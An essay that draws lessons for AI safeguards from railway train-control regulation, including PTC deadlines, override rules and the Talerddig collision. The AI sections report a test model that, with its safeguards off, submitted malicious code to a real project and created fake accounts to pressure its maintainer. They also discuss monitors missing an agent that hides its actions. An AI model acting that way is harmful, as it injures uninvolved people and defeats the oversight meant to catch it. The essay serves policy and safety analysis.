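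The person who decides to override is usually under pressure to keep going. The rail unions feared that a looser rule would encourage railroads to put off repairs, for example by running a defective train past one workshop to a more distant one. A commuter railroad replied that the speed limits would prevent this, because one slow train delays all those behind it. That seems right for a busy commuter line, but less convincing for a freight line with a few slow trains a day, where a 49 mph limit may cause almost no disruption.

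The timing of an override matters more than the total time a control is off. Suppose a control prevents 80 of every 100 accidents that would otherwise happen. If random faults disable it 1 per cent of the time, it still prevents about 79. If it has no faults but people override it in a quarter of the cases where it would have prevented an accident, it prevents only 60, even though the overrides may total no more than a few seconds a year. An operator could truthfully report that the control was available 99.99 per cent of the time.

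This suggests that rules should be fairly lenient about isolating broken equipment, provided the train then slows down, and much stricter about overriding equipment that works. Many organisations do the opposite, because isolating equipment requires paperwork, while overriding it only requires pressing a button.

### Who is the crew of an AI system?

The person who can override the control on a train is the driver, who is easy to identify and will probably be the first to die if the decision is wrong. With an AI system, at least three different parties might be able to override the control, and none of them has to be near the resulting harm.

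A user may be able to approve an action that a permission check has held back, much as a train driver can forestall automatic braking by acknowledging a warning. Drivers using the Automatic Warning System (AWS) can start to acknowledge warnings out of habit, and users can fall into the same habit with approvals. If an agent asks an office worker to approve 200 actions a day and one dangerous request appears each month, the worker will see about 4,000 requests for every dangerous one, and by then approval will be automatic. An agent that asks only before it deletes records or sends money abroad might produce three requests a day, few enough for a person to think about each one.

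A deployer can switch off a control by changing the software around the model. It has the same motive as the train operator at Southall, because a check that wrongly blocks work costs money every day, while the accident it might prevent has probably never happened. A developer can remove controls for whole groups of customers, as Anthropic does when it supplies Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers it uses on Fable 5. Developers may have good reasons for this, but one such decision can affect thousands of systems, while a driver who switches off equipment affects only one train.

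Even specialists can get the conditions wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, tested Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards off and internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

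The testers removed the safeguards for a legitimate reason, which was to find out what the model could do without them. Giving a model internet access can also be reasonable in a test. The danger came from doing both at once, much as a train without AWS is more dangerous where a freight train may cross its path than on an empty line. The safeguards might not have stopped the model anyway, since a classifier can miss malicious code that looks like an ordinary contribution. Cutting the connection to real projects would have stopped it, whatever it tried to do.

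The maintainer was not part of the test and had no chance to refuse. A driver who isolates AWS shares the risk with the passengers, and so has at least some reason to be careful. People who switch off a control on an AI system may bear none of the risk, so the case for restricting them by law is stronger than it is for drivers.

### Rules for switching off an AI control

The American distinction between a train already on its way and one that has not left would suit AI well. If a control fails while an agent is moving a company's files, stopping at once might leave them in a worse state than before, so the agent could continue to the next safe stopping point. It should not begin another task until the control works again.

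If the system keeps running in the meantime, it should have reduced powers. How much they are reduced should depend on which protection remains, as the American speed limits do.

| System | Control that is off | What the system may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Controller on a gas main | Separate pressure limiter | Hold a lower pressure, with an engineer on site |
| Agent that pays invoices | Bank's payment limit | Prepare payments for a person to send |
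| Model under a security test | Cyber safeguards | Attack copies of systems on a closed network |

These restrictions would also give the operator a reason to repair the control, as long as they are inconvenient. If the first restriction is too easy to live with, a second, tighter one after 24 hours, like the one in the American proposal, would help. For example, the gas controller might have to hand over to manual operation after a day. The company should have to show beforehand that it still has someone who can run the main by hand, because without such a person this would be a poor rule.

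Switching off a control should require a second person's consent. The Atlantic Coast Line's two levers used this principle, but the driver and fireman were both on the same late train. It would be better to ask someone who won't be held responsible for the delay, such as a safety engineer outside the production team, or the regulator if the control will be off for more than a few hours. The Florida railroads got a decision within a day, so outside consent can be quick if an official is on duty to give it. For a single override, the second person may take too long to reach, and a written reason afterwards may have to be enough.

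An AI system must not be able to supply that consent itself. The model in the UK test created false identities without being asked to, and an agent could use the same trick on a system that accepts approval from any account with the right name. The approval should come through something the agent cannot reach, such as a physical key or a device the second person carries. For the same reason, the agent should have no access to the switch that isolates its control, even if it has a convincing explanation of why the control is faulty.

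Operators should record every override and isolation in a log that neither the AI system nor the person who overrode the control can alter. The log should distinguish a control that failed from one that somebody switched off, which the American definition of a cut-out does not do. It should also show overrides as a share of interventions, as well as per hour of operation. If a pressure limiter on a gas main intervened 40 times in three months and engineers overrode it 30 times, the limit may be too low for normal work, or the engineers may have stopped taking the limiter seriously. The regulator should send someone to find out why before the main is damaged.

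## Whether the controls work and what they prevent

A control can fail even when nobody overrides it or switches it off, because a part breaks or its designers assumed something untrue. Railway regulators try to catch such faults by asking for evidence before a system enters service, and investigators have to explain the ones that get through.

### How regulators approve a train control

Older American rules prescribe the equipment itself. eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* requires a track circuit to register a train when someone lays a resistance of 0.06 ohms across dry rails. The circuits must also respond when a hand-operated switch facing the train is open by a quarter of an inch or more. An inspector can check either requirement in a few minutes with simple tools, but such rules fit only the equipment known when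 they were written.

The 2005 performance standard left the design of a new computer-based system to the railroad but required it to show that the system would be at least as safe as what it replaced. The 2010 PTC rules require more. If a railroad adds PTC to its existing signals without building it to full fail-safe principles, the system must remove at least 80 per cent of the risk from the accidents PTC is meant to prevent.

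An inspector can't measure the 80 per cent figure directly, so the railroad has to make its case in writing. It first submits a development plan, which describes the design and explains how the system will perform the required functions. If the Federal Railroad Administration is satisfied, it gives the design a type approval, which other railroads can then rely on. The railroad also submits a safety plan, which covers the system as that railroad has built it and includes a hazard log, a risk assessment, test results and training arrangements. The railroad may not use the system in normal service until the agency approves the safety plan and certifies the system. This second step is necessary because a sound design can still fail if a railroad loads the wrong track data.

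The rules also require each railroad to record which software version belongs at each location and how staff will confirm that the right version is installed after they replace a part. An approval means little if nobody can tell whether the equipment in use is still what the regulator approved.

A performance standard suits new technology better, but the people who write the safety argument want to conclude that the system is safe. A regulator without enough engineers of its own may check only whether the argument is complete, not whether it is true.

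### Needless stops and missed dangers

A faulty train control may brake a train that is in no danger, or it may let a train run into danger. Engineers try to make nearly all faults be of the first kind. The Pennsylvania Railroad began using continuous train control on its 54-mile Lewistown branch in July 1923. Its signal engineer reported 368 failures in the nine months to March 1924, more than one a day, even though engineers had made 25 changes to the device. *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* records that he counted these separately from the "very few" cases in which the equipment falsely showed a clear line. He said many of the 368 failures were repeated faults in the same parts and that most could be cured.

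Needless stops carry some risk, because every unplanned stop puts an unexpected red signal in front of the next driver. This happened before the Elstow collision, when an AWS fault that was safe by the engineers' definition stopped the first train.

Dangerous faults are rarer, and they are much harder to notice because they have no visible effect until a train needs the protection. At Khandallah in Wellington, New Zealand, a commuter train passed a red signal in June 2026 and hit a concrete stop block at 33 km/h. News Wire's *Khandallah train crash interim report, red signal passed and brake trip failed* (2026) says a trackside device meant to trip the brakes did not engage, although the emergency brake came on in the same second as the train passed the signal. Investigators have not yet explained why.

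The Washington Metro collision of 22 June 2009 shows that a fault can defeat fail-safe design. A train running under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, and nine people died. The NTSB found that a track circuit had stopped detecting trains. Fail-safe circuits protect against a loss of current, but this equipment generated a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the block appeared empty while a train stood in it. The control system then sent the following train a command to proceed at speed.

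The circuit had been unreliable since maintenance staff replaced a part five days earlier. After near-collisions in 2005, Metro's engineers had devised a test for this kind of fault, but the maintenance staff were not using it.

Wrong data can cause the same kind of failure in equipment that is working correctly. In October 2017, a signalling computer on the Cambrian lines in Wales, which use ETCS, restarted without its temporary speed restrictions, although a screen showed staff that they had been loaded. British investigators found that one train approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. ETCS did not brake the train because it was within the limit in the computer's data.

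An overstated braking rate is just as dangerous when nobody has made a mistake entering it, as in the fatal collision at Talerddig, on the same lines, in October 2024. The rate came from a railway standard, but it assumed better grip than the train had that evening.

### What happened at Talerddig

On 21 October 2024, a westbound train from Shrewsbury was due to stop in a passing loop at Talerddig to let an eastbound train pass. The westbound train slid through the loop onto the single line beyond and hit the other train head-on. One passenger died and four people were seriously injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig, Powys* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

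| Event | Speed of the westbound train | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ETCS applies the full service brake | 91 km/h | 640 m before the stopping point |
| ETCS commands the emergency brake | 80 km/h | 500 m before |
| Train passes the stopping point | 54 km/h | 0 m |
| Collision | 39 km/h | 1,080 m beyond |

ETCS worked correctly. On good rails, this type of train slows at about 0.88 m/s² with its brakes fully on, and from 91 km/h it would have stopped in roughly 360 metres. On the slippery rails in the loop, it slowed at only 0.29 to 0.39 m/s². At the middle of that range, it needed about 940 metres to stop, but only 640 were available. The emergency brake didn't help, because on these trains it brakes no harder than the full service brake. Beyond the loop, the line runs downhill at 1 in 56 and the rails were even more slippery, so the train stopped slowing down.

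Trains carry sand for this situation and drop it in front of the wheels to restore grip. The automatic sander did not work, probably because of electrical faults. Staff had tested it the day before by pressing a button and watching sand come out, but the button used a different circuit from the one the brakes rely on, so the test could not have found those faults. The driver, who had never used an emergency sander and could not remember any training in it, did not think to use the one on the train. The investigators' simulations indicate that working sanders would have prevented the accident.

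The designers of the signalling had considered slippery rails. A Network Rail document from 2010 said that allowing for every level of grip would make the system "overly conservative in normal operation", and that drivers would have to adapt when grip was very low. If ETCS had assumed a braking rate of 0.34 m/s² all year, a train at 130 km/h would have needed about 1,900 metres to stop instead of 740, and the line would have carried fewer trains. The investigators objected that conditions before the loop were normal for a damp autumn, and that these trains could not reliably meet the assumed braking rate in such conditions without sand. Nobody responsible for the line or the trains seems to have realised how much the system's safety depended on the sanders.

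Confidence in ETCS had also weakened another defence. British railways normally keep 180 metres clear beyond a stop signal in case a train overruns. Because ETCS supervises trains continuously, the Cambrian project got permission in 2009 to use a shorter distance, which was 81 metres at Talerddig. A seven-page risk assessment covered all the Cambrian lines without looking at any particular place. It relied on a target that ETCS would fail to enforce a limit no more than twice per billion hours on each train. This target applied to the control equipment and did not account for leaves on the rails.

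The full 180 metres would not have stopped this train either. But the investigators think a detailed assessment might have identified a loop that leads onto a downhill single track with a long record of poor grip, and led the railway to slow trains before they reached it.

ETCS was also intervening more often than the train operator knew, because the operator lacked the software to read the recorder that logged interventions. The recorder on the other train in the collision showed that ETCS had applied the service brake 17 times in the previous 21 days. The cab display can leave out the early warnings for a speed restriction that closely follows another, which may have caused some of these interventions. The British rail regulator had raised this problem during early testing of the system, and investigators found no record of a formal reply.

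### Has PTC reduced accidents?

PTC was operating on 57,536 route-miles in the United States by 2020, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. In January 2021 the NTSB "took a victory lap", according to a Trains Magazine story carried by the locomotive engineers' union (BLET (2021)). The board had reason to be pleased, but the number of accidents PTC has prevented is hard to estimate.

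Reportable train accidents of all kinds on American railways fell from more than 3,000 in 2005 to fewer than 2,000 in 2012, when hardly any trains were running under positive train control (PTC). Collisions fell too. Some of that decline came from the recession, which reduced traffic, and some from better track, equipment and training. Crediting PTC with the whole improvement between 2005 and today would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect.

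The deadliest accidents are too rare to show whether PTC works. Between the Act of 2008 and the completion of PTC in December 2020, four fatal passenger train accidents occurred that the NTSB said PTC would have prevented: in the Bronx in 2013, Philadelphia in 2015, DuPont in Washington State in 2017, and Cayce, South Carolina, in 2018. They killed 17 people. At that rate, about two such accidents would be expected in the six years after completion. Even if PTC had no effect, the chance of having no such accidents in those six years would be about one in seven.

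The NTSB's longer list, which includes freight trains, allows a better test. It averages about three preventable accidents a year, or 18 in six years. If the underlying rate had already halved before PTC, the expected number in six years would still be nine, and the chance of three or fewer would be only about 2 per cent. But the comparison is fair only if the NTSB keeps choosing accidents to investigate in the same way, which it has no duty to do.

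The expected effect of PTC is too small to see in national death totals. The regulator expected it to save only a little over four lives a year, and several hundred people die on American railways annually, most of them trespassers or people at level crossings. Several of the worst accidents since 2020 had causes outside PTC's four functions. An Amtrak train derailed on defective track near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, killing three people. Another hit a lorry at a level crossing at Mendon, Missouri, in 2022, killing four. An overheated wheel bearing caused the 2023 freight derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, which spilled toxic chemicals. In March 2024 a freight train did run into the back of another at Lower Saucon, Pennsylvania, but its crew was supposed to be driving by sight, and PTC does not prevent collisions at the low speeds this requires.

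The number of times the equipment brakes a train overstates the number of accidents it prevents, because in most cases the driver would presumably have braked a moment later. If every train in the Welsh operator's fleet of 24 had as many interventions as the one in the report, counting each as a prevented accident would mean that ETCS prevents some 7,000 accidents a year on a few quiet rural lines. American railroads have to report only the interventions that probably did prevent an accident, which is a better measure, but somebody at the railroad still has to guess what the driver would have done.

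A lack of deaths can mislead in the other direction, by making a control seem unnecessary. In Britain, trains have repeatedly taken slow junctions too fast because drivers misread the signal for the route. At Spital Junction near Peterborough, trains did this at two to three times the permitted speed in 2022 and 2023, and the first almost overturned. Similar incidents followed at Grantham in February and September 2025. In the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the chief inspector warns that an absence of serious accidents does not necessarily indicate safety, and that universal ATP in the UK is "a very long way off". Continuous supervision would have braked these trains, but a table of accidents would not include them.

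I am fairly confident that the 2008 Act led railroads to install PTC, because 14 years of voluntary policy had not produced a national network. PTC almost certainly stops some trains that would otherwise have crashed, since that follows from how it works. I am much less confident in any precise number of lives saved.

### Canada without an equivalent

Canada is the closest thing to a comparison group. Its largest railways also operate in the United States, where their trains must carry PTC. But Canada has no nationwide equivalent, as The Safety Mag's *'Canada's railways remain vulnerable' says TSB* reports. Canada's Transportation Safety Board has been asking for one for nearly 25 years, and since 2023 it has opened at least eight investigations in which physical protection was missing or inadequate.

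One of them concerned a near-collision, of the kind PTC is meant to prevent, between two commuter trains at Burlington, Ontario, on 14 March 2024. A train leaving Aldershot station passed a stop signal, ran through a switch and entered a track on which another train was approaching. The crews stopped the trains about 549 feet (167 metres) apart, with more than 400 passengers on board, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Near-collision between commuter trains in Burlington, Ontario, highlights need for physical defences* (2026).

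In Montréal in November 2023, a freight crew passed a signal that required them to go slowly and be ready to stop. They believed the track was clear, accelerated, and saw a stationary commuter train too late to avoid hitting it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Safety communications related to TSB investigation R23D0108* (2025) points out that Canada's defences consist mainly of rules, instructions and procedures. These all depend on the crew, so they all fail if the crew misreads a signal. American PTC would have limited the train's speed, though it might not have prevented the collision.

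These cases show that well-known kinds of accidents still happen where drivers have modern training but no automatic protection, but not how many accidents PTC has prevented in the United States. Estimating that number would require accident rates per train-mile for similar lines in Canada and the United States.

The American law has, however, affected Canada a little. After two of its trains collided at Delta, British Columbia, in 2023, the American railroad BNSF voluntarily installed PTC on its line there, using the same approach as in the United States (Canadian Association of Railway Suppliers, *Transportation Safety Board of Canada Continues Quest for PTC-Like System*, 2026). BNSF already had a proven system and staff who knew how to use it, which must have made the decision much easier.

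### What engineers can prove about an AI control

A braking curve comes with a proof that a train below the permitted speed will stop in the distance available, provided its brakes take hold within the assumed time and slow it at the assumed rate or better. Talerddig did not disprove this, because the train there could not achieve the assumed rate. Investigators could afterwards measure the shortfall.

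Hard limits on AI systems allow the same type of proof. If a bank's software rejects every payment above £500, and an AI agent has no other way to pay, the agent cannot make a £600 payment. Engineers can check that the software compares each payment with the limit correctly, and then look for other ways the agent could pay. The second job, which corresponds to checking the rails, is harder.

Nobody can write such a proof for a classifier that blocks "harmful output", because no measurable line separates harmful text from harmless text. Even the people who label the test examples disagree. If two experts differ on three requests in every 100, a classifier that scores 99 per cent against one expert's labels may score only 96 or 97 against the other's, so a claim of 99.9 per cent accuracy would mean very little.

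Developers have to measure a classifier's error rate on a sample, and the size of the sample limits what they can claim. If a classifier catches all of 300 harmful test requests, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than 1 per cent of requests like those. Supporting a miss rate of one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion test requests with no misses. ETCS engineers can calculate a failure rate from the known behaviour of each component instead of running a test that long.

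### A million requests

Suppose an AI model receives 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 | 999,990 |
| Blocked | About 10 (9.9 on average) | About 5,000 |
| Let through | 0.1 on average | About 994,990 |

The filter works very well by most standards, missing only one harmful request in every ten million requests of all kinds. Yet only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare. Catching 99.9 per cent of them instead of 99 would hardly change that proportion. Only reducing false alarms would help the 5,000 wrongly blocked.

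A more careful second check can do that. Suppose it looks only at the requests the first filter has flagged, confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 98 per cent of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks stop about 9.4 harmful requests and wrongly block 100. Missing slightly more harmful requests in order to block fewer harmless ones is worthwhile if a miss means some offensive text, but not if it could mean a biological weapon. In practice the second check would probably do worse, since the harmless requests that reach it are those that most resemble harmful ones.

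People could also review the flagged requests. At two minutes each, 5,010 requests would take 167 hours, and reviewers would find about one harmful request every 17 hours. In a comment on the operators of automatic Underground trains, the chief inspector of British rail accidents observed that people are bad at watching over a machine when they have too little to do, and reviewers would have much the same difficulty.

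The calculation also assumes that people who make harmful requests try only once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A provider can lower that chance by suspending the account after a few blocked requests.

### Error rates that developers have published

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported figures for both types of error in 2025. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, 86 per cent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needs less computing power and reported that it refused about 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, the number of wrongly blocked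 requests in the example above would fall from 5,000 to about 500.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes a monitor for requests about biological threats. The monitor caught 305 of the 309 conversations that testers had identified as unsafe, or 98.7 per cent. With only four misses, the true miss rate on similar conversations could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3 per cent.

These figures don't support a ranking of the companies. One set of tests used artificial attacks, the other used conversations produced by human testers, and each company decided what counted as harmful. The rates also apply only to particular versions. The share of Fable 5 sessions handed to the weaker model is not an error rate, because Anthropic deliberately handed over most biology requests, including harmless ones.

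These documents are useful and more informative than anything most high-risk AI providers publish, but the developer designs the test, runs it and decides which results to release. A railroad also writes its own safety plan, but the regulator can reject it.

### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

Some controls are meant to detect misconduct by the model itself, such as an agent hiding what it has done. Their error rates are even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many cases there are to find. The worked example assumed a known number, 10 harmful requests in a million. If a monitor flags no misconduct in a million actions by an AI agent, there may have been none, or the monitor may be unable to recognise it, just as the track circuit at Fort Totten failed to detect a train that was there.

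Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that people had not intended. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

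METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to believe that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they might help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public report would have come away with too favourable a view, and only an outsider with access to the withheld examples could correct it.

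The reason METR gave for the low risk will also hold only for a limited time. A branch line with unreliable signals may be safe because its trains are slow, but the railway would have to repair the signals before running faster trains. Similarly, METR's judgement relied on the limits of Anthropic's models in July 2026. Those models are becoming more capable every few months, so the judgement needs repeating for each new model.

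## Deadlines and their extension

American railways missed the deadlines set by the train-control order of 1922 and the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and the government extended both. After the extension under the 2008 act, railways installed protection on every line the law covered. The programme under the 1922 order stopped with most of the network unprotected, and railways later removed some of what they had installed.

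### The order of June 1922

Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission the power to order train control in 1920. The Commission issued a tentative order in January 1922 and a final one on 13 June. According to Railway Signal Engineer's *Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C* (1922), the final order applied to 49 railways, each with revenues of at least $25 million a year. By 1 January 1925, each had to equip one passenger locomotive division, typically about 100 miles of main line, and the locomotives that ran on it.

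Most of the railways objected that no device was ready and that they had not had time to test the newer kinds. They also argued that spending the money on block signals, extra tracks or removing level crossings might improve safety more. The Commission answered that automatic train control had "long since passed the experimental stage". The Commission had studied the subject for 15 years, and inspectors had recently watched three installations in daily use. All three were ramp systems, in which part of the locomotive touches a metal ramp beside the rail.

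The inspectors recorded 659,875 operations, and in 15 of them, or about one in 44,000, the equipment falsely showed a clear line. But the line was clear in nearly all of those operations. The equipment correctly indicated caution or stop only 2,998 times, so it missed about one in 200 of the cases that required a warning. It was still useful as a second defence behind an alert driver, but this failure rate supports the railways' complaint more than the Commission allowed.

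The Commission's better argument was that equipment improves through use. A federal board had recommended train control in 1911, and the Commission said that if the railways had acted then, they would already have solved many of the problems they were now complaining about. Daily use reveals defects, so a railway that waits for a perfect device may wait indefinitely. Some railways wanted more time to test the newer devices, but when the hearings closed in the spring of 1922, only a few had arranged such tests or were planning to. The Commission gave the railways six months more than the tentative order had and required monthly progress reports.

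### The second order and the Delaware & Hudson

The Commission issued a second order on 14 January 1924, almost a year before the first deadline. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* reports that the order required 47 of the original railways to equip another division and 45 new ones to equip their first, all by 1 February 1926. The two orders together covered 94 of the country's 194 larger railways.

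In March, 88 railways asked the Commission to cancel the second order and allow another year for the first. They proposed that a joint committee choose devices for testing, and that no railway complete its installation until the committee had reported on the first ten miles. The Commission excused three of the new railways and, in July 1924, suspended the order indefinitely for the other 42. It offered to help with tests but said this must not become an excuse for delay.

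The same decision, reported in *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order*, found that many railways under the first order had not worked with "due diligence". Most had rejected the ramp devices that the Commission had approved and had spent two years testing devices that work by magnetism across a gap, which they expected to prove better. They may have been right, since a ramp striking a fast locomotive causes severe shocks. But someone is always developing a better device, and a regulator that accepts this as a reason to wait will find it hard to set any date. Commissioner Esch, dissenting, wrote that Congress and the Commission had been pressing the railways for more than 18 years "with scant results".

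The Delaware & Hudson, one of the original 49 railways, challenged the order in court. In May 1925 three federal judges ruled that the order was constitutional and that the Commission had investigated adequately. They also held that the government could require railways to experiment, because only real traffic would show whether the devices worked. The company lost on almost every point but gained about 18 months, because the Commission had changed its specification in July 1924. The change was meant to make compliance easier by letting an alert driver prevent an automatic stop. Railway Signaling's *The Train Control Situation* explains that the judges considered it large enough to restart the two years' notice that the law required.

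The magazine expected the ruling to have little practical effect, because the Commission was already generous with extensions to any railway that seemed to be trying. On 1 January 1925, only the Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe had completed a new installation on time. Three other railways had equipment they had installed before the order.

By January 1926, according to *Train Control Progress in 1925*, 24 of the 45 railways still under the first order had finished. Only two had finished the division required by the second order, which was due a month later. Most had given the second order little thought, because they wanted the Commission's verdict on their first division before paying for another. The Commission was partly to blame, since it issued only five final reports in 1925.

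### How the first mandate faded

In the spring of 1928 the Commission held hearings on whether to order more train control. Most of the 168 railways involved asked it not to. Railway Signaling's *Signal and Train-Control Hearing Ends* (1928) reports the case made by R. H. Aishton of the Association of Railway Executives. He said the railways had spent $323.7 million on safety equipment in eight years, of which only $22.4 million, or 7 per cent, was for train control that the Commission had ordered. Ten passengers had died in train accidents in 1927, the fewest on record, while 2,371 people had died in accidents at level crossings.

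British ministers accepted much the same argument in 1995, and the figures supported the railways. Some of the other evidence was weaker. A vice-president of the New York, New Haven & Hartford testified that his company had no record of train control preventing an accident. The installation the company had been ordered to make covered about 60 miles and had been in service for less than three years, so there might well have been no accident for it to prevent.

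On 26 November 1928 the Commission decided not to order any more installations. It told the railways to spend generously on safety and to put the money where it would protect the most people. Railway Signaling's *I.C.C. Signal Hearing* reports Commissioner Patterson's 1946 statement that the railways, once they had completed the installations already ordered, had for the most part been free to use their own judgement. By 1947, train stops or train control covered about 14,100 miles of track, or 6 per cent of the track on which the larger railways ran passenger trains.

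Trains had become faster in the meantime, and several serious accidents led the Commission to act again. Its order of 17 June 1947, published in *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, applied wherever trains ran at 80 mph or more. Railways had to install a train stop, train control or continuous cab signals, which repeat the signal inside the cab but need not brake the train. About 27,000 miles of track had none of these. This time the Commission set intermediate targets. Most railways had to equip a quarter of their affected track by the end of 1948, half by 1949, three quarters by 1950 and the rest by 1951. Those with the most track had until 1952.

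A railway could also comply by running its trains more slowly. *Railroads Request Relief From the I.C.C. Signal Order* (Railway Signaling, 1947) describes petitions from companies weighing this choice. The Santa Fe proposed installing train stops on its main routes from Chicago to Los Angeles and Houston, where it needed speeds well above 80 mph. It asked for an extra year and planned to slow trains elsewhere where feasible. The Missouri Pacific, which put the cost of compliance at $9.5 million, began tests to see how lower speeds would affect its timetable. A limit of 79 mph is still common on American passenger lines. The rule therefore improved safety, but it often did so by slowing trains, and left drivers as unprotected as before.

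By 1971 the Federal Railroad Administration, which had taken over railway safety, was letting companies remove the train stops of the 1920s. *PC Can Remove Train Stop on 1720.7 Road Miles* (Railway System Controls, 1971) reports that the agency gave this permission to Penn Central, whose trains had collided near Darien less than two years earlier. One reason for such removals was that the equipment was obsolete and worn out. Another was that lines with it had been no safer than lines without it. Companies had also added better signals and radios, which gave drivers and dispatchers more information but could not brake a train.

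### A deadline that hardly anyone could meet

Under the 2008 Act, railroads had to submit plans for positive train control (PTC) by April 2010 and have the system in place by 31 December 2015. In August 2012 the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that most railroads would miss the deadline. By the end of that year they had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside units, but had fully equipped fewer than 1 per cent of the locomotives. In 2013 GAO reported that only one of the four largest freight railroads expected to meet the deadline.

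The regulator asked Congress for the power to extend the deadline on particular lines, certify systems provisionally and accept other safety equipment in the meantime. GAO supported the request, but Congress did not grant it. Congress also passed none of the bills that would have moved the deadline for everyone. One of these, introduced in 2013, would have moved it to the end of 2020, when the railroads finished.

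The fixed date also made it harder to see how late the work was. Railroads had to update their plans if their schedules changed, but the regulator could not properly approve a plan that ended after the legal deadline. GAO found that by 2015 no railroad had submitted an update showing that it would be late, even though many were telling GAO that they would miss the deadline. Railroads also often left obstacles out of their annual reports, so the regulator could not easily tell Congress which ones were in trouble.

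In September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads that GAO interviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three could not give a date. Five expected to finish on their own tracks by the deadline. Twenty-seven wanted an extension, although several said it would not change their plans.

They disagreed about the form of the extension. Fourteen wanted one new date for everybody, nine wanted the regulator to decide case by case, and three wanted a mixture. Supporters of a single date pointed out that railroads sharing track could not sensibly work to different deadlines. They also doubted that the regulator could judge so many requests, since it had 13 technical staff for PTC and a single safety plan could run to more than 5,000 pages. One large railroad feared that the first company to finish would suffer the early breakdowns alone and be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Others replied that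 a new date for everyone would let some railroads put the work off again.

From January 2016 the regulator would have been able to fine railroads that had not finished installing PTC, for example $25,000 for a wilful failure to complete a section of track. Some railroads worried more about their liability if an accident happened while they were breaking the law. In autumn 2015 several of them, including BNSF and Union Pacific, warned that they would stop carrying passengers and poisonous chemicals on lines that required PTC but lacked it. Many commuter trains run on freight railroads' track, and many waterworks rely on chlorine delivered by rail, so by then strict enforcement would have hurt commuters and water companies at least as much as the railroads. Congress extended the deadline at the end of October, two months before it expired.

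### The conditions of the 2015 extension

The new law gave every railroad until 31 December 2018. A railroad that needed longer could have up to two more years, but it had to qualify. GAO lists what a commuter railroad had to do by the end of 2018:

- install all its PTC hardware
- acquire the radio frequencies it needed
- finish training its staff
- submit a revised plan with a new schedule
- certify that it would comply fully by the date in that schedule
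- begin using PTC on trains in regular service on at least one part of its network, or meet another test set by the Secretary of Transportation

The large freight railroads and Amtrak had to have PTC in operation, or on trial in regular service, over most of the territory where it was required.

Every railroad also had to submit a new plan by 27 January 2016, with milestones for installing equipment, acquiring frequencies and training employees. Railroads could now give dates they expected to meet. The law required annual progress reports, and the regulator used its own powers to demand quarterly ones. It published the results, so a city could see whether its commuter railroad was falling behind. It could also fine a railroad for missing a milestone in its plan, without waiting for the final deadline.

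Even so, GAO estimated in March 2018 that between 7 and 19 of the 29 commuter railroads might neither finish by the end of the year nor start the trials in regular service that would qualify them for more time. Fourteen planned to start field testing less than a year before the deadline, although the regulator expected such tests to take at least a year. One had not yet chosen a system. Industry representatives complained that the regulator had sometimes given railroads inconsistent information. Only four railroads finished by the end of 2018, and nearly all the others needed the extra time. The last finished in the final days of December 2020.

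The regulator had expected PTC to save a little over four lives a year, so the five-year delay would have led to about 20 more deaths if no line had been protected until the end. The true figure is probably lower, because many lines had working PTC before 2020. The derailment at DuPont and the collision at Cayce, which killed five people in total, both happened after the original deadline. Refusing the extension would have prevented these accidents only if the railroads had stopped running trains, because the equipment was not ready.

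### Why the second extension worked better

Progress reports alone cannot explain the difference, because the railways of the 1920s had to report every month. The two programmes differed more in the following ways.

| | Order of 1922 | Act of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What each company had to equip | One division, with more to follow if the Commission ordered it | All the lines that the law covered |
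| Dates before the final one | None for installation | Milestones in each railroad's own plan |
| How a company got more time | By asking, usually with some evidence of effort | By meeting conditions in the statute |
| Who could move the date | The Commission, which had set it | Congress only, after 2020 |

The hardware condition was probably the most important, because a railroad had to buy and install all its equipment before it could ask for the last two years. By then it had spent much of the money and had little to gain from further delay. In 1925, by contrast, "diligence" could mean a few miles of test track. The limit on the regulator's discretion also mattered, because an agency that can grant one more year will always face a sympathetic case for doing so.

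Congress also avoided much argument by deciding once, in the 2008 Act, which kinds of line needed PTC. Later disputes were mostly about exceptions and dates. The Interstate Commerce Commission, by contrast, had needed a new order for each further division, and each order gave the railways another chance to dispute the cost.

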